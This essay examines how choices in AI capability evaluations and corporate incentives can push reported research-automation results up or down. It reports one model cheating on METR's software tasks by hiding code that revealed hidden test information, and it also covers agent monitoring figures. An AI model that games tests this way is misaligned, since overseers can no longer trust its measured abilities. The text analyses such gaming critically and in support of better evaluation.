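METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that the choice of test tasks can substantially lower a result. About 15% of the tasks in METR's suite are public, so a model might have seen them during training. Leaving them out is a sensible precaution, and for most models it changed the time horizon by 5 to 10%. But for Claude Opus 4.6, it lowered the time horizon at 50% reliability from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

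Nearly all of that drop came from the RE-Bench tasks, the tasks closest to AI research. On one reinforcement learning task, Opus 4.6 succeeded every time, whereas Opus 4.5 had never succeeded. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores seemed legitimate. A developer that took the precaution would have removed the research tasks on which its model had improved most.

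Excluding a few tasks is often harmless. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), dropping two of 50 software tasks changed no agent's score by more than 2.33 percentage points and reversed no ranking. Larger cuts are less suspicious if someone else chose the tasks in advance. For example, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used the "lite" version of MLE-bench, a set of 22 of the 75 competitions that the benchmark's creators recommend to testers with limited resources.

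Replacing easy tasks can also lower a score. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, including 40 that every recent model solves. If the developer replaces those 40 with harder tasks and the model solves 10 of them, its score falls to 30% although its ability has not changed. OpenAI similarly revised MLE-bench for GPT-5.6, replacing saturated or uninformative competitions with newer ones. It noted that the new version was closer to saturation than the original, so such a revision need not lower scores.

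Impossible tasks lower every score on a test. OpenAI stopped using its question set based on 20 internal bottlenecks partly because a review found that some problems could not be solved under the test conditions. If four of 20 questions are impossible, a model that solves 10 has a published score of 50%, even though it solved 62.5% of the solvable questions.

### Runs in which the model cheats

In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship, on a suite of software tasks. It found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to get a better score. In some runs, for example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon at 50% reliability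 in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The spread is so large because METR calculates the figure by fitting a curve, in which the chance of success on a task is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). *t* is the time a human expert needs, *h* is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when *t* equals *h*, and METR needs failures on long tasks to locate that point. If the cheating runs count as successes, fewer failures remain, and the curve may not fall to 50% until tasks are far longer than those tested. None of the suite's tasks was longer than 30 hours as of March 2026, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

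The choice also affects how the model compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

Scoring these runs as failures is reasonable if the question is whether the model did the work, since an engineer who fakes a passing test has not fixed the program. OpenAI's shortened version of PostTrainBench also gives cheating runs a score of zero. But a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so scoring the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

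METR believes that the prompt and the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A developer could therefore lower a score by leaving loopholes in a test and scoring every run that used one as zero. Closing the loophole and repeating the run would usually be better than any of the three treatments.

METR considered none of its three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level.

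### The human baseline

In METR's formula, success depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*, so if every human had finished in half the time, every model's time horizon would be half as long. METR's human testers are skilled contractors with about five years' relevant experience on average, but they start each task without background knowledge, like a new hire. A developer that timed its own engineers on familiar code would get shorter human times, and therefore a shorter time horizon for the same model. That might be the fairer comparison if the question is whether the model could replace those engineers.

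Human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' time horizons by around 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the human sample as very small and biased. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, raises a problem that would make the estimates too low. METR uses the same success rate for tasks of every length, and the post proposes comparing models with the success rate humans achieve instead. For example, if only 35% of experts complete a very long task, a model that succeeds 40% of the time has beaten them but still falls short of a 50% standard.

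Other tests build the comparison into the scoring scale. In one of OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.6, the model has to speed up the training of a small language model, and its score is the percentage of the original training time it saves. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so a score of 72% looks mediocre but nearly matches the human record. A solution that trained the small model twice as fast as the human record would score only 86%.

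OpenAI's version of PostTrainBench caps each task's score at 1, which a model gets for matching a reference model that has already had the relevant training. A model that achieved 1.5 times the reference improvement on one task and half of it on another would average 1.0 without the cap and 0.75 with it.

OpenAI's revised MLE-bench also changes the comparison group, replacing the human leaderboard with strong solutions that OpenAI generated using extra compute. A model with a middling rank on the new scale could still have earned a medal on the old one, so a reader who assumed the competitors were human would underestimate the model.

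### The wording of a survey

Survey questions matter more once a model saturates the automated tests, as Claude Opus 4.6 did. Suppose a developer asks 20 researchers about a new model. Two say it could replace a junior researcher today without help. Nine say it could do so after three months' work on better tools, and 14 say it already does most of what they would give a junior colleague. The developer could publish any of these numbers as the share of staff who think the model can do a junior researcher's job.

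The right question depends on the threshold. The strict question is closer to Anthropic's full-substitution threshold, and the third is closer to OpenAI's High level, which is about having a capable assistant. A developer that used the strict question for an assistant-style threshold would get a low result without testing what its own policy describes.

A developer can also lower a survey result by asking for yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities. If 20 researchers each think there is a 45% chance that the model could replace a colleague, they may all answer "no", and the developer could then report that none of them believed the model had this ability. Asking for probabilities would have produced an average of 45%.

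Answers about speed depend just as much on how the question is worded. If an engineer spends half the day coding and AI doubles their coding speed, they finish the day's work in three-quarters of the time. That engineer would answer "twice as fast" to a question about coding and "a third faster" to one about the whole job. The broader question is usually a better measure of research progress, so the lower figure is also more accurate here.

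### The summary sentence

The developer with the 20% model could write that it "solved 20% of research tasks, well below our threshold". That is true but omits the 83% success rate over several attempts. The sentence would be fair if nobody could tell which attempt had succeeded. Otherwise, it would present a low score that comes from counting only one attempt as a limit on what the model can do.

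Small differences in phrasing can be informative. In summarizing its assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research staff, which gives at least a rough idea of how far away it was. On dramatic acceleration, Anthropic wrote only that the model did not cross the threshold, which would be true whether the model was at a tenth of the threshold or just short of it.

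A range is harder to misread than a single figure. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a best estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes for the model's time horizon, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. If a threshold were set at four hours, readers could see from the range that the model might already have crossed it.

A summary of someone else's work can lose information in the same way. In its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI mentions the cheating METR found and explains that METR did not consider the time horizon robust, but leaves out all three estimates. It can be reasonable to omit figures that their own source distrusts, and OpenAI points readers to METR's full report. But someone who read only the system card would not learn that the estimates ranged from 11 hours to more than 270.

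### Details to look for

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposed that regulation require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, including the assumption that testers adequately drew out the model's abilities. The table lists the details an outsider would need to notice each of the choices above. A missing detail may only mean that the report is short, but an unexplained change from the previous report deserves more attention, especially if the score was approaching a threshold.

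| Choice | Details the report should give | Reason to ask questions |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Number per task, the rule for combining them, success rate on each task | A single-attempt score on work that a computer can check cheaply |
| Computing and tools | Token and time limits, effort setting, scaffold, scores at several budgets | The score was still rising at the largest budget |
| Model version | Exact checkpoint, its date and restrictions, whether staff use a stronger model | Training continued after the tests |
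| Tasks | Full count, exclusions and when the developer decided on them, an older model's score on the new set | The excluded tasks are those on which the model improved most |
| Cheating | The definition, number of cheating runs, scores under each treatment | Many zeros for cheating and no repeat runs |
| Human baseline | Who the humans were, their experience, time limit and success rate, any ceiling on the scale | A new comparison group without scores on the old scale |
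| Survey | Exact questions, who received them, all the answers, including probabilities | The question is stricter than the threshold |
| Summary sentence | Best estimate, range of uncertainty, distance from the threshold | "Does not cross" with no figure |

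## Why a developer might want a low result

A developer that can lower a result without falsifying anything might do so to avoid the duties attached to a capability threshold, to keep rivals unaware of its progress, or to give critics and plaintiffs less evidence to use. Each of these incentives is weaker than it first appears, and a developer that acts on them risks exposure. Whether understating is worthwhile depends on the size of that risk and on whether the company has an easier way to achieve the same goal.

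### The cost of crossing a threshold

A developer that crosses a threshold may have to spend money on security and monitoring, delay a launch, and give up some privacy to outside reviewers. The delay may well be more expensive than the security and monitoring, because newer models overtake a frontier model within months. A model that would sell for six months loses nearly a quarter of that time if it launches six weeks late. When Anthropic commissions a full outside review under its policy, the reviewer receives a risk report with almost no redactions and has 30 days to comment publicly, including on any key claims it disagrees with. The reviewer must protect confidential information but can otherwise criticize the company freely.

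Crossing a capability threshold can add little burden in practice. Anthropic launched its planned security projects while it still placed its models below the research threshold, so staying below it would not save that money. Its compulsory review applies only to heavily redacted reports, so Anthropic could avoid the review by redacting less, although it also lists outside review among its goals for that threshold. OpenAI has a stronger motive to stay below its Critical level, because it has promised to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

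The motive to underreport also matters only near a threshold. If duties begin at an acceleration factor of two, a developer at 1.2 has none to avoid, and a developer at four would struggle to hide that it had passed the threshold.

A developer might even want to stay below a threshold for reasons it considers responsible. Anthropic's policy argues that if one company paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic used this argument legitimately, to justify an open change to its commitments. But a manager who believed it could conclude that a slightly low result makes the world safer by keeping the careful company in front.

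### What rivals learn from a high result

AI companies learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, because sharing detailed information privately is socially and legally difficult, according to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Researchers at AI companies told Cotra, who works at METR, that they study other companies' system cards and risk reports to see how those companies handle practical problems such as monitoring. These researchers would also notice a high result on AI research automation.

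A developer could extend its lead by concealing how much AI speeds up its research. Suppose two laboratories start level, and one uses AI to progress at 1.5 times the old pace while the other continues at the old pace. After a year, the faster laboratory has made 18 months' progress and leads by six months. If it had published its acceleration factor at the start, the other might have copied its approach and matched its pace after six months, and the lead would have stopped growing at three months. The faster laboratory could use the extra three months to train a stronger model before anyone else saw the need to hurry.

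This assumes that the rival would not have found out otherwise, which is doubtful. Frontier developers run similar experiments on similar models, and they can judge each other's progress from the products they release. Cotra complains that the public documents rarely include enough detail to be as useful as they could be. An acceleration factor alone would not tell rivals how to automate their research.

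A developer can protect its methods by redacting them, as Anthropic says it does, without publishing a false figure. But readers who see a redacted number may suspect a high one, whereas readers who see "1.2" will probably not look further. A false figure might therefore tempt a developer whose lead depends on rivals not suspecting that the lead exists. For most developers, though, competition seems a better reason to say little than to say something untrue.

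### Public fear and lawsuits

A developer that announced a model able to replace its entire research staff would be telling the public that AI can do the work of some very highly skilled people. Workers in less specialized office jobs would infer that AI could replace them too. A finding that AI was dramatically accelerating research would also add to fears that AI systems are improving too fast for anyone to control.

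On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The plaintiffs warn that systems able to learn and manage tasks by themselves could lead to a permanent loss of control. They are suing under California's unfair competition law, and also accuse the companies of putting public health at risk and disrupting people's use of their own property, including computers.

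Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. If a defendant had published a finding that AI had doubled the company's rate of progress, the plaintiffs could use it as evidence of that practice.

The plaintiffs already rely heavily on the companies' own words. They quote Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2015 that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%.

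OpenAI has another reason to be careful about the word "self-improving". In October, eight states sued it, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. The states also want a court order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). In September, Florida had asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight.

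Public statements by AI companies' leaders are a fair objection to the claim that these companies fear being quoted, but a forecast about the whole industry is less useful to a plaintiff than a measurement of the defendant's own model. Amodei gave his estimate in public, and *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders co-wrote a September 2026 paper warning that AI could soon speed up its own development. An executive can give such warnings for years without admitting that self-improvement is happening in the company's own laboratories.

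Lawsuits also make understating the result riskier. In American civil cases, plaintiffs can usually demand relevant internal documents, and a draft with a higher figure than the published one would let them add a claim of deception to their complaints. The legal theory behind the November suit is untested. A day after the filing, no court had ruled on it and no defendant had filed a response. Slowing down carries legal risk too, since a separate suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

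### When understating pays

A simple rule combines these considerations. Let *C* be the cost of crossing the threshold, including anything the developer would lose to rivals or plaintiffs by publishing a high result. Let *p* be the probability that someone exposes the understatement, and *L* the loss if that happens. A developer that cares only about money gains by understating when

*p* × *L* < *C*

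If a hypothetical developer crossed the threshold, it would have to spend $60 million on extra security and would lose $40 million through a delayed launch, so its cost of crossing, *C*, is $100 million. The law sets a fine of $1 million for a false report. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected fine is $100,000, a thousandth of *C*. Better detection would not remove the financial incentive to underreport, because even certain exposure would cost the developer only $1 million.

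But a developer that gets caught loses more than the fine. It would probably have to pay the $100 million after all. Suppose it would also lose $400 million in contracts with customers who no longer trusted its safety claims, and 30 senior researchers would resign, each costing $10 million to replace. The table adds these losses one at a time. Reporting honestly becomes cheaper once the chance of exposure exceeds *C* divided by *L*.

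| Losses if exposed | Total (*L*) | Honesty is cheaper if the chance of exposure exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Fine only | $1 million | Never |
| Fine and the cost of crossing | $101 million | 99% |
| The above and lost contracts | $501 million | 20% |
| The above and lost staff | $801 million | 12.5% |

At a 10% chance of exposure, this developer would still gain by understating, since its expected loss is $80 million. Understating would stop being profitable at about a one-in-eight chance of exposure. If the chance stayed at 10%, deterring the developer through the fine alone would require raising it from $1 million to $200 million. Reducing the cost of crossing the threshold would also deter understating. If the developer had already built the extra security, *C* would fall to $40 million, and understating would stop being profitable at a 5.4% chance of exposure. A company that prepares early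 therefore has less reason to understate later.

The chance of exposure depends mainly on how many people know. If each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of revealing the truth, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for *n* people. This is about 5% for five people, 12% for 13, and 87% for 200. The developer in the example would do better to be honest once 14 people know, when the chance reaches 13%.

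Anthropic has promised to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees. It also lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy. These measures should make exposure much more likely, but the formula overstates the effect because colleagues share loyalties and confidentiality agreements, so their decisions are not independent. Employees who read a report may also never see a test result or earlier draft that contradicts it.

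The hypothetical loss of $700 million in contracts and staff would follow only if someone could show that managers knew the figure was too low. A developer that understates its automation by choosing among defensible methods might never face anything worse than suspicion, which is already widespread. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters in September that outsiders can't completely trust laboratories to tell them about the safety of their models, and that the tests laboratories publish may not have represented how the models were used.

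The rule describes a temptation and can't predict what a particular company will do. Many people won't approve a false report even when it would be advantageous. A company that believes in its own thresholds would also consider the harm that missing safeguards might do to others. But the person who approves the report may have different interests from the company. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date could gain from a low result even if it is a very bad risk for shareholders.

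### French firms with 49 employees

Under French labor law, a firm with 50 employees has duties that a firm with 49 does not, such as setting up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme. Using tax data from 1995 to 2007, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* that French manufacturers clustered at 49 employees and far fewer had 50. Normally, the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. About 12% of firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly 49 for two years running, while 4% of those with 47 stayed at 47.

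Garicano and colleagues concluded that some firms were limiting their growth to avoid the duties. They estimated that the rules acted like a 2.3% tax on labor, and that a firm's costs jumped at the fiftieth employee by about a fifth of one worker's annual wage. If they were right, a fairly small cost was enough to change firms' behavior.

However, employers had reported the headcounts in the tax data themselves. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recalculated each firm's size from payroll records, which are much harder to manipulate, and the spike at 49 vanished. Many firms had grown past the threshold but reported a headcount below it.

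Honest mistakes can't easily explain the pattern. At most sizes just below the threshold, about half of firms declared fewer employees than the payroll records showed, but at 50 the share rose to about 70%. Firms with 50 employees became more likely to understate by exactly one, firms with 51 by exactly two, and so on, which put the declared figure at 49 each time.

Firms could understate their headcount because outsiders had nothing better than the declared figure. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) explains that calculating the legal headcount required full details of every labor contract, which workers and outside unions could not get. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the *declared* size passed 49. Penalties for a false declaration were practically nonexistent, so *p* × *L*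 in the decision rule was close to zero, and almost any cost of crossing the threshold made understating worthwhile. Even so, the threshold increased the share of understating firms by only about 20 percentage points, which suggests that many employers don't take every profitable chance to misreport.

The two teams still disagree about how much the duties cost. Garicano and colleagues had also found a fainter jump in payroll data, which gave similar cost estimates. Askenazy and colleagues think those estimates may be too high because they are based on the assumption that firms obeyed the law. Both accounts support the claim that thresholds change behavior, but Askenazy and colleagues' account is closer to the case of AI developers because it concerns what companies report.

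A self-assessed threshold is easier to stay under. AI developers write their own thresholds and decide whether their models have reached them, while French firms can't change the 50-employee threshold that legislators set. A French firm that reports 49 employees when it has 52 has also made a plainly false report. "Dramatic acceleration" isn't measured by a count, so a developer can stay below that threshold by deciding a few doubtful questions in its own favor.

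Understating is also harder to detect among AI developers. Askenazy and colleagues needed many firms of about the same size and an independent payroll record for each. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and their thresholds differ, so comparing them will not reveal a spike just below a threshold. The nearest equivalent is one company's record over time. If its estimates rose steadily and then stopped just short of the threshold for several reports in a row, outsiders would have good reason to ask for the underlying records. They are also more likely to ask, because frontier developers attract far more attention than a French manufacturer with 52 employees.

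### Rewriting the threshold instead

An AI developer can often change its own rules, whereas French firms had to obey the law or evade it. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework". If a threshold becomes inconvenient, the company can publish a new one instead of risking a scandal by misreporting a result. This is the best argument against expecting strategic underreporting, and Anthropic's record supports much of it. The table lists the policy changes most relevant to thresholds and safeguards, mainly from Anthropic's log.

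| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold into two levels, for automating entry-level work and for dramatic acceleration | More specific |
| May 2025 | Excluded more types of insider from the attackers its security standard had to stop | Looser |
| February 2026 | Dropped the entry-level research threshold and the pledge to pause | Looser |
| 2 April 2026 | Specified that "doubling" refers to progress in capabilities and not to researchers' productivity | Ruled out the reading that would be easier to reach |
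| 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Closer to the actual threat, according to Anthropic |

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level research threshold. It said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy that contained the threshold. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

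Anthropic could barely rule out that its model had crossed the threshold, but it removed the threshold publicly and explained why. It also had less to gain from a low result than its old policy implies. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. By August 2026, OpenAI was also openly rewriting its framework as its models approached the levels the framework set.

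However, openly revising commitments can damage trust in a developer. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some said that nobody should put any trust in laboratories' safety commitments.

The decision rule can also account for the option of rewriting the threshold. Suppose that the invented developer would lose $50 million in goodwill by doing so, half of what crossing the threshold would cost. Understating would then be better than rewriting only if the chance of exposure were below about 6% (50 divided by 801), compared with a limit of 12.5% without the option to rewrite. At the 10% chance of exposure used earlier, the developer would rewrite its threshold rather than understate its result or honestly report crossing.

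Rewriting a policy also takes time. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to its policy, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. A developer that gets an unwelcome score a week before a launch may not be able to do this in time, and a rewrite so soon after the score would look terrible. Each rewrite probably makes readers less willing to accept the next one. Companies may also lose some of their freedom to revise these frameworks because, as GovAI notes, the frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

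Changing the threshold also does not hide the result. If a developer reports that AI has tripled its rate of progress, rivals can see that figure and a plaintiff can quote it, whether the threshold is two or ten. A developer worried mainly about competitors or courts would still have a reason to publish a lower number.

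## Why a developer might want a high result

A low result would help protect a developer from rivals and plaintiffs, but it would disappoint investors. Investors pay for growth they expect in later years, and a developer whose AI speeds up its own research can promise better models sooner. In early November 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the sale could be the biggest of its kind ever.

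Customers also have reason to reward a high result. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the kind of coding agents their own researchers use, so reporting that those researchers depend on them all day also advertises the product. Ambitious recruits may prefer a laboratory where agents do the dull work.

A claim of rapid automation can also help a company persuade policymakers. Anthropic published its automation figures days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown, and *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the figures as fleshing out that plan. High figures make the plan look more urgent.

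Some investors are skeptical, though. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) reports that Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said in October that four conditions for models to build improved successors remained unmet.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and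 run experiments with less supervision. The intern is not a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the company could announce it without taking on any new duties.

Much of the evidence concerned how heavily researchers used coding agents. OpenAI ranked its researchers by usage and valued that usage at the prices it charges outside customers. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI also counted every eight hours of agent running time as one workday. By that measure, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents had run for fewer total hours than its people worked.

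An agent that runs around the clock logs three agent-workdays in 24 hours, so a team could reach 3.0 by keeping one agent per person running continuously. The time counts equally whether the agent discovers a better training method or repeats a failed experiment. Jungco (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that the number may sound like three additional researchers. Kahn reported it in Fortune as more than three days of "research output", although OpenAI had measured effort.

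Other figures came closer to measuring results. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents. Researchers asked for help less often in one of the main internal support channels, and one support team stopped holding office hours.

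OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Code for research and infrastructure made up the largest share in January. By August, agents were doing noticeably more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of experiments, while high-level planning remained a very small share. This suggests people still decided what to try, but the amount of text is a poor measure of planning because an important decision may take only a sentence.

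To measure success, OpenAI had an AI system judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them and estimate how long each task would have taken a person. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. Over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These tasks are also shorter than the few days mentioned in the definition of the intern.

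OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes from its success rates, which could make the agents look either better or worse than they are. Suppose agents clearly succeed at 50 of 100 tasks, clearly fail at 20, and have uncertain outcomes on the other 30. The published rate would be 50 out of 70, or 71%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%.

Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. The objection is strong because the definition does not specify a success rate or limit human help, so almost any useful agent could meet it with enough attempts and human help.

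But OpenAI also wrote that overall progress would probably not keep up with the measures it had published, and that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. It reported that, in the week after it restricted work on its Astra model, other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed within the training work it analyzed. A company that only wanted to impress people would be unlikely to disclose how easily its researchers had worked around a safety restriction.

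### Anthropic's 26%

On 17 September, Anthropic announced that Claude led 26% of its internal AI research and development work in August. The word "led" comes from a scale that Epoch AI proposed in June. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a frontier laboratory into more than 60 tasks, such as monitoring a training run, and rates how far current AI automates each one.

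| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing useful | All the work |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The same work as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | Large parts, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the parts together |
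| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Anthropic applied the scale to its own records. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned each kind a level.

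AI reached at least level 3 on more than 90% of the work and level 5 on none of it. IT之家 puts the earlier share of work led by Claude at less than 1% in February, while *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, Reuters, 2026) puts it at 1% in March.

The share of tasks above a threshold can jump even when the underlying ability improves steadily, so a rise from 1% to 26% does not mean that Claude's contribution grew 26-fold. Suppose a model could do 70% of the steps in a typical task by itself in February and 85% in August, and the evaluator assigns level 4 whenever the model does at least 80%. Many tasks would move from level 3 to level 4, although the model's share of the steps in each had risen by only about a fifth.

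The 26% does not give the acceleration factor either. If AI made 26% of the work, measured by time, instant and left the rest unchanged, the work would take 74% as long, which is about 1.35 times as fast. But people still spend time supervising the tasks that Claude leads, and the many level 3 tasks probably go faster too. The true speedup could therefore be higher or lower than 1.35, even before allowing for experiments that have to wait for chips.

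EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) adds that the index describes how Anthropic divides its work, not how well its models do research compared with people. A laboratory could score higher with the same model if it trusted its models more or was under more pressure to hurry. Claude's involvement in the ratings is another weakness. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on the scale "quite subjective". Anthropic describes the index as an early-stage tool and notes that laboratories have no common method that would allow comparisons between them.

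Anthropic published two other measurements alongside the index. One covered the oversight of its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, and a monitoring system checked more than a billion of their decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Other monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week after agents had acted, and roughly the 50 most serious went to human reviewers. The other measurement was the share of computing power for AI research that went to safety work, which was about 6% in one week in July. Anthropic called this figure conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally.

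Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let outside evaluators from several organizations monitor these figures, with access comparable to its own risk assessors'. An independent team that rated even a few hundred of the same tasks could show whether Claude's ratings were too generous.

### How much of this is marketing

Some commentators suspect that recursive self-improvement has become a slogan. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) wrote, "I think it's their new AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's older and vaguer goal. These commentators have a better case against some of the numbers that companies published earlier in the year.

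Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* summarizes some of Anthropic's evidence. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI.

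The eightfold figure shows how misleading a count of code can be. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each project still needed the same amount of code and other work, then cutting coding time to zero would only double the number of projects they could finish and the amount of code they could produce. Since the amount of code rose eightfold, at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. Perhaps each project now uses more code, much of it for ideas that nobody would have bothered to test before.

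Kwa, a METR researcher, used this sort of reasoning to estimate the real gain from Anthropic's figure, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, also disputes the staff estimate. In an earlier discussion of the claim that AI would write 90% of code, Redwood guessed that even this would not double engineers' productivity, because AI makes it easy to generate code of very little value.

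The choice of cases can also make a model look better than it is. The Decoder (2026) reports that Anthropic examined 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken a poor detour, and that Mythos Preview suggested a better next step in 64% of them. Since Anthropic picked moments when people had gone wrong, the result does not show that Claude has better judgment in general. A fair comparison would also include moments when the person had chosen well and Claude might have suggested something worse.

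However, the claim that AI is speeding up research considerably has support from outside the companies. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers this consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). The estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, and covers only Anthropic. It makes the companies' claims hard to dismiss entirely as advertising, but eight times the code still means far less than eight times the progress.

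### The economics of voluntary disclosure

The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), concluded that a company will disclose everything, even when no law requires it to, if people can trust what it publishes and assume the worst when it is silent.

In a simple model, every developer knows its own automation score, any score from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and investors like high scores. A developer can withhold its score but can't lie about it. If investors assumed that silent developers were average, they would credit each with 50, so every developer above 50 would publish. The silent ones would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing, and investors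 are right to treat silence as bad news.
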